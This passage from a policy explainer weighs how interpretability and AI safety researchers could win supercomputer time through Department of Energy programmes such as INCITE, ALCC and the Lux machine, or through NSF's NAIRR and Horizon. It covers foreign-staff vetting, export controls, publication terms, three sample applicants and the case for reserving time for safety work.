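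Access for foreign staff is a bigger practical issue. INCITE is open to researchers outside the United States, and its 2026 project leaders include researchers at University College London, the Sorbonne, the University of Melbourne and Israel's Weizmann Institute. But winning time does not give each team member an account. The department's standing rules (Order 142.3B) require a laboratory to review and approve foreign nationals' access, even for unclassified work. The department looks especially hard at ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OLCF's Lux page doesn't mention foreign nationals, so it's unclear whether the mission's vetting adds anything to these checks.

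Under US export control rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even if both people are in the United States. INCITE asks applicants to identify controlled software and data in their proposals. Published software and research are normally exempt, so an interpretability team that uses an open-weight model and public code has little to declare, while a company that brings unreleased software may have a lot.

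Every institution on an INCITE project must also sign the centre's user agreement, and a delay in signing can put the award at risk. Universities that regularly partner with a national laboratory have often signed already, but a small organisation may need to find a lawyer first.

Teams that use the machines for free must share their results. INCITE projects must also acknowledge the programme in their publications, file regular reports and answer an annual survey. A team that pays to keep its results private must still win the same INCITE competition. On Lux, paying partners deal directly with OLCF.

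Most interpretability researchers want to publish, so these terms suit them. They suit safety research less well when it finds something dangerous, such as an easy way to stop a model from refusing to help with weapons. A team can presumably leave out such details without the whole project being treated as paid work, but it would be wise to ask the centre before applying.

### Does interpretability count as eligible science?

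On paper, interpretability projects can get time through INCITE and ALCC, since neither programme excludes the study of AI models. INCITE accepts computer science and welcomes large AI projects, and ALCC lists computer science among the fields it has supported. But interpretability proposals compete with physics and medicine for the same hours, and they must show reviewers why it matters how a language model works.

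The awards so far show what has persuaded them. Argonne's AuroraGPT, a project to build language models for science, has 3 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026, up from 920,000 at Argonne the year before. Other projects in the summaries from INCITE (2026) include:

- a 100-billion-parameter model of veterans' health records, to help identify patients at risk of suicide, with 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora
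- a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, trained further on networks of genes and proteins, with 750,000 node-hours on Frontier
- a "trustworthy" model of turbulence, with 650,000 node-hours on Frontier

So the department is plainly willing to spend machine time on very large language models. None of the 2026 projects appears to be mainly about what happens inside one. The health project comes closest, since the team also plans to develop ways of explaining the model's behaviour to doctors. (The Llama project has "mechanistic" in its title, but the mechanisms are biological.)

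ALCC offers a better precedent. For 2025–26 it gave Oumi, a company that develops open AI models, 145,628 node-hours at Oak Ridge and 100,000 at Argonne for "Causal Online Alignment for Reliable Foundation Models". Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, which is closer to AI safety than to physics. The Oak Ridge time alone would be enough compute for a project the size of Gemma Scope. The award list gives only the title, so it's unclear whether the team studied any model's internals. But the award shows that research on the reliability of AI models can win machine time, even when a company leads it.

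The Genesis awards are a little more encouraging for interpretability researchers than the mission's list of challenges suggests. The Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) lists 278 projects alphabetically, and several of roughly the first 130 are about protecting or checking AI systems. They include work at the University of Arizona on making scientific AI robust against attack, "guardrails" for AI-driven research at Old Dominion University, and a Purdue project on provenance in scientific models. None of these titles mentions the internals of language models. Still, the teams managed to present research on AI reliability as part of a science programme, and interpretability researchers could do the same.

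They can also cite national policy. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for breakthroughs in interpretability because nobody understands the inner workings of the most advanced systems well. It assigns the main research programme to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Energy is not on that list. A smaller item names it among several agencies that should organise a hackathon to test AI systems, and another part of the plan includes it among the agencies that should develop the science of evaluating models.

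The plan therefore makes interpretability a national priority but doesn't assign it to the Department of Energy. This matters more for Genesis, which has its own list of challenges, than for ALCC, whose selection criteria mention "DOE and National priorities". ALCC applicants can reasonably cite the plan. The Genesis order also cites it, but only to support using AI to speed up science.

A proposal to study a model the department relies on will probably do better than one to study language models in general. AuroraGPT is an obvious candidate. If Argonne wants scientists to trust AuroraGPT's answers, research into how it produces them is easy to defend as mission work. 1% of AuroraGPT's allocation on Aurora would be 30,000 node-hours.

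### How three applicants would fare

A university group with four GPUs and a collaborator at Argonne could ask for discretionary time in December 2026, get its code running on one of the laboratory's machines, and then apply to ALCC in January, assuming the usual calendar. If it were awarded about 100,000 node-hours on Frontier from July, it could train a large set of sparse autoencoders. The collaborator isn't formally required but helps a lot, because someone at the laboratory knows what the technical reviewers look for and can connect the project to the department's work. If the collaborator is also on a Genesis project, the group may even get time on Lux. The group has a good chance of success, perhaps better than even over two rounds, provided it already has money for salaries.

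A non-profit with ten staff, several of them foreign citizens, and no contacts at a laboratory is probably eligible for more than its staff think. ALCC's list of eligible groups does not name non-profits, but the programme gave 667,000 node-hours at Argonne to a neutron-star project at the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute in New York. The American Museum of Natural History leads an INCITE project with 400,000 node-hours on Frontier, and the project's team includes people in Finland and Taiwan. However, both are established scientific institutions with staff who know how to deal with federal paperwork.

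The paperwork may take the non-profit more effort than the machine time is worth. It would have to write a long proposal, sign a user agreement and wait for the laboratory to approve each foreign colleague. If one approval is late, the rest of the team can run the experiments and share results from an open-weight model, but that's awkward for exploratory research. Lux is out of reach because the non-profit can't afford the minimum purchase and very few Genesis projects are led by a non-profit. Its best option is probably to join a university's proposal for large jobs and use the free National Deep Inference Fabric for small ones.

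An AI company has the most options. If it is willing to publish, it can compete for free time like anyone else. JPMorgan Chase, GE Aerospace and the fusion company Type One Energy all lead INCITE projects for 2026, and Oumi, an AI company, has also won free time. If it wants to keep its work secret, it can pay for time on Lux. The minimum purchase equals 320 GPUs running for six months, which is a lot of computing for a start-up but trivial for one of the largest developers.

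Those large developers also have a reason to avoid Lux, because studying a closed model there would mean copying its weights to a machine that other organisations use. A company might want much tighter security than "moderate" for an asset worth billions of dollars, and it could study the model on its own GPUs instead. Paid time on Lux is therefore more likely to help smaller companies that work on open-weight models than to give outsiders access to the most advanced closed models.

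### Two alternatives outside the department

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, matches US-based researchers and teachers with computing from federal agencies and companies. NSF leads it and began the pilot in January 2024. Its first call for projects gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so interpretability researchers had much less need to justify their topic than at the Department of Energy. US universities and non-profits can both apply. NAIRR awards are usually far smaller than INCITE's, but most interpretability experiments don't need that much computing. NAIRR is the better place to start for a group that has outgrown four GPUs and needs 16 or 32.

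Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, is for larger jobs. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that the NSF-funded machine has 4,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs and began serving its first researchers in November. It ranks 24th on the TOP500, ten places below Lux, but the two are about equal for AI. The Texas centre rates Horizon at 20 exaflops in 16-bit formats, but that figure probably includes sparsity. Without sparsity, Horizon would reach about 10 exaflops, the same as Lux.

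Horizon also runs CUDA code without any porting and, unlike Equinox, is known to be running.

The announcement does not explain how new users can apply, and it describes the first users only as "the nation's leading researchers". NSF gave out most of the time on Horizon's predecessor, Frontera, through open competitions for researchers at US institutions, and will probably do something similar for Horizon. The planned uses, from earthquakes to astronomy, are similar to the Department of Energy's. But NSF supports basic computer science for its own sake, pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric and has a named role in the AI Action Plan's interpretability programme. An academic who wants thousands of NVIDIA GPUs in 2027 should probably try Horizon, in Texas, before applying to Argonne.

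### Should safety research have reserved time?

One way to address all these obstacles would be to reserve a share of the department's machines for AI safety research, including interpretability. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, has done this on a small scale with its own GPU cluster. The argument for a public version is that everyone benefits if AI systems become easier to check, but no single scientific field has much reason to give up its own hours for that. The machines' owners already reserve time for other purposes, including INCITE's early-career track and the half of Lux set aside for Genesis.

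Interpretability projects would need little machine time. One percent of Frontier's annual capacity is about 860,000 node-hours, which is about what a single ordinary INCITE project uses and enough for 7 to 22 projects the size of Gemma Scope. On Lux, 1% would be 35,000 node-hours, enough for 4 to 12 projects of that size.

The opposing view, which is more or less official policy, is that scarce machines should serve the department's own missions. ALCC emphasizes areas "directly related to the DOE mission", and according to Darío Gil the laboratories are short of computing even for the Genesis Mission. The Institute for Progress's complaint that Genesis has too many goals also supports this view, though it wasn't discussing interpretability. Every field can also make a case for a guaranteed share. If safety research gets one, cancer research will reasonably ask for the same, and soon little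 machine time will be left to compete for.

Scarcity is a weak argument against reserving a share as small as 1%. A better objection is that nobody has shown that good interpretability proposals are being turned down under the present rules. The programmes do not publish refusals by subject, and few interpretability researchers seem to have applied. If reserved hours went unused, or went to weak projects because there were few others, the case for reserving more would suffer. A sensible first step would be for a centre to invite interpretability proposals in its next call, see how many arrive, and give discretionary time to the best of them.
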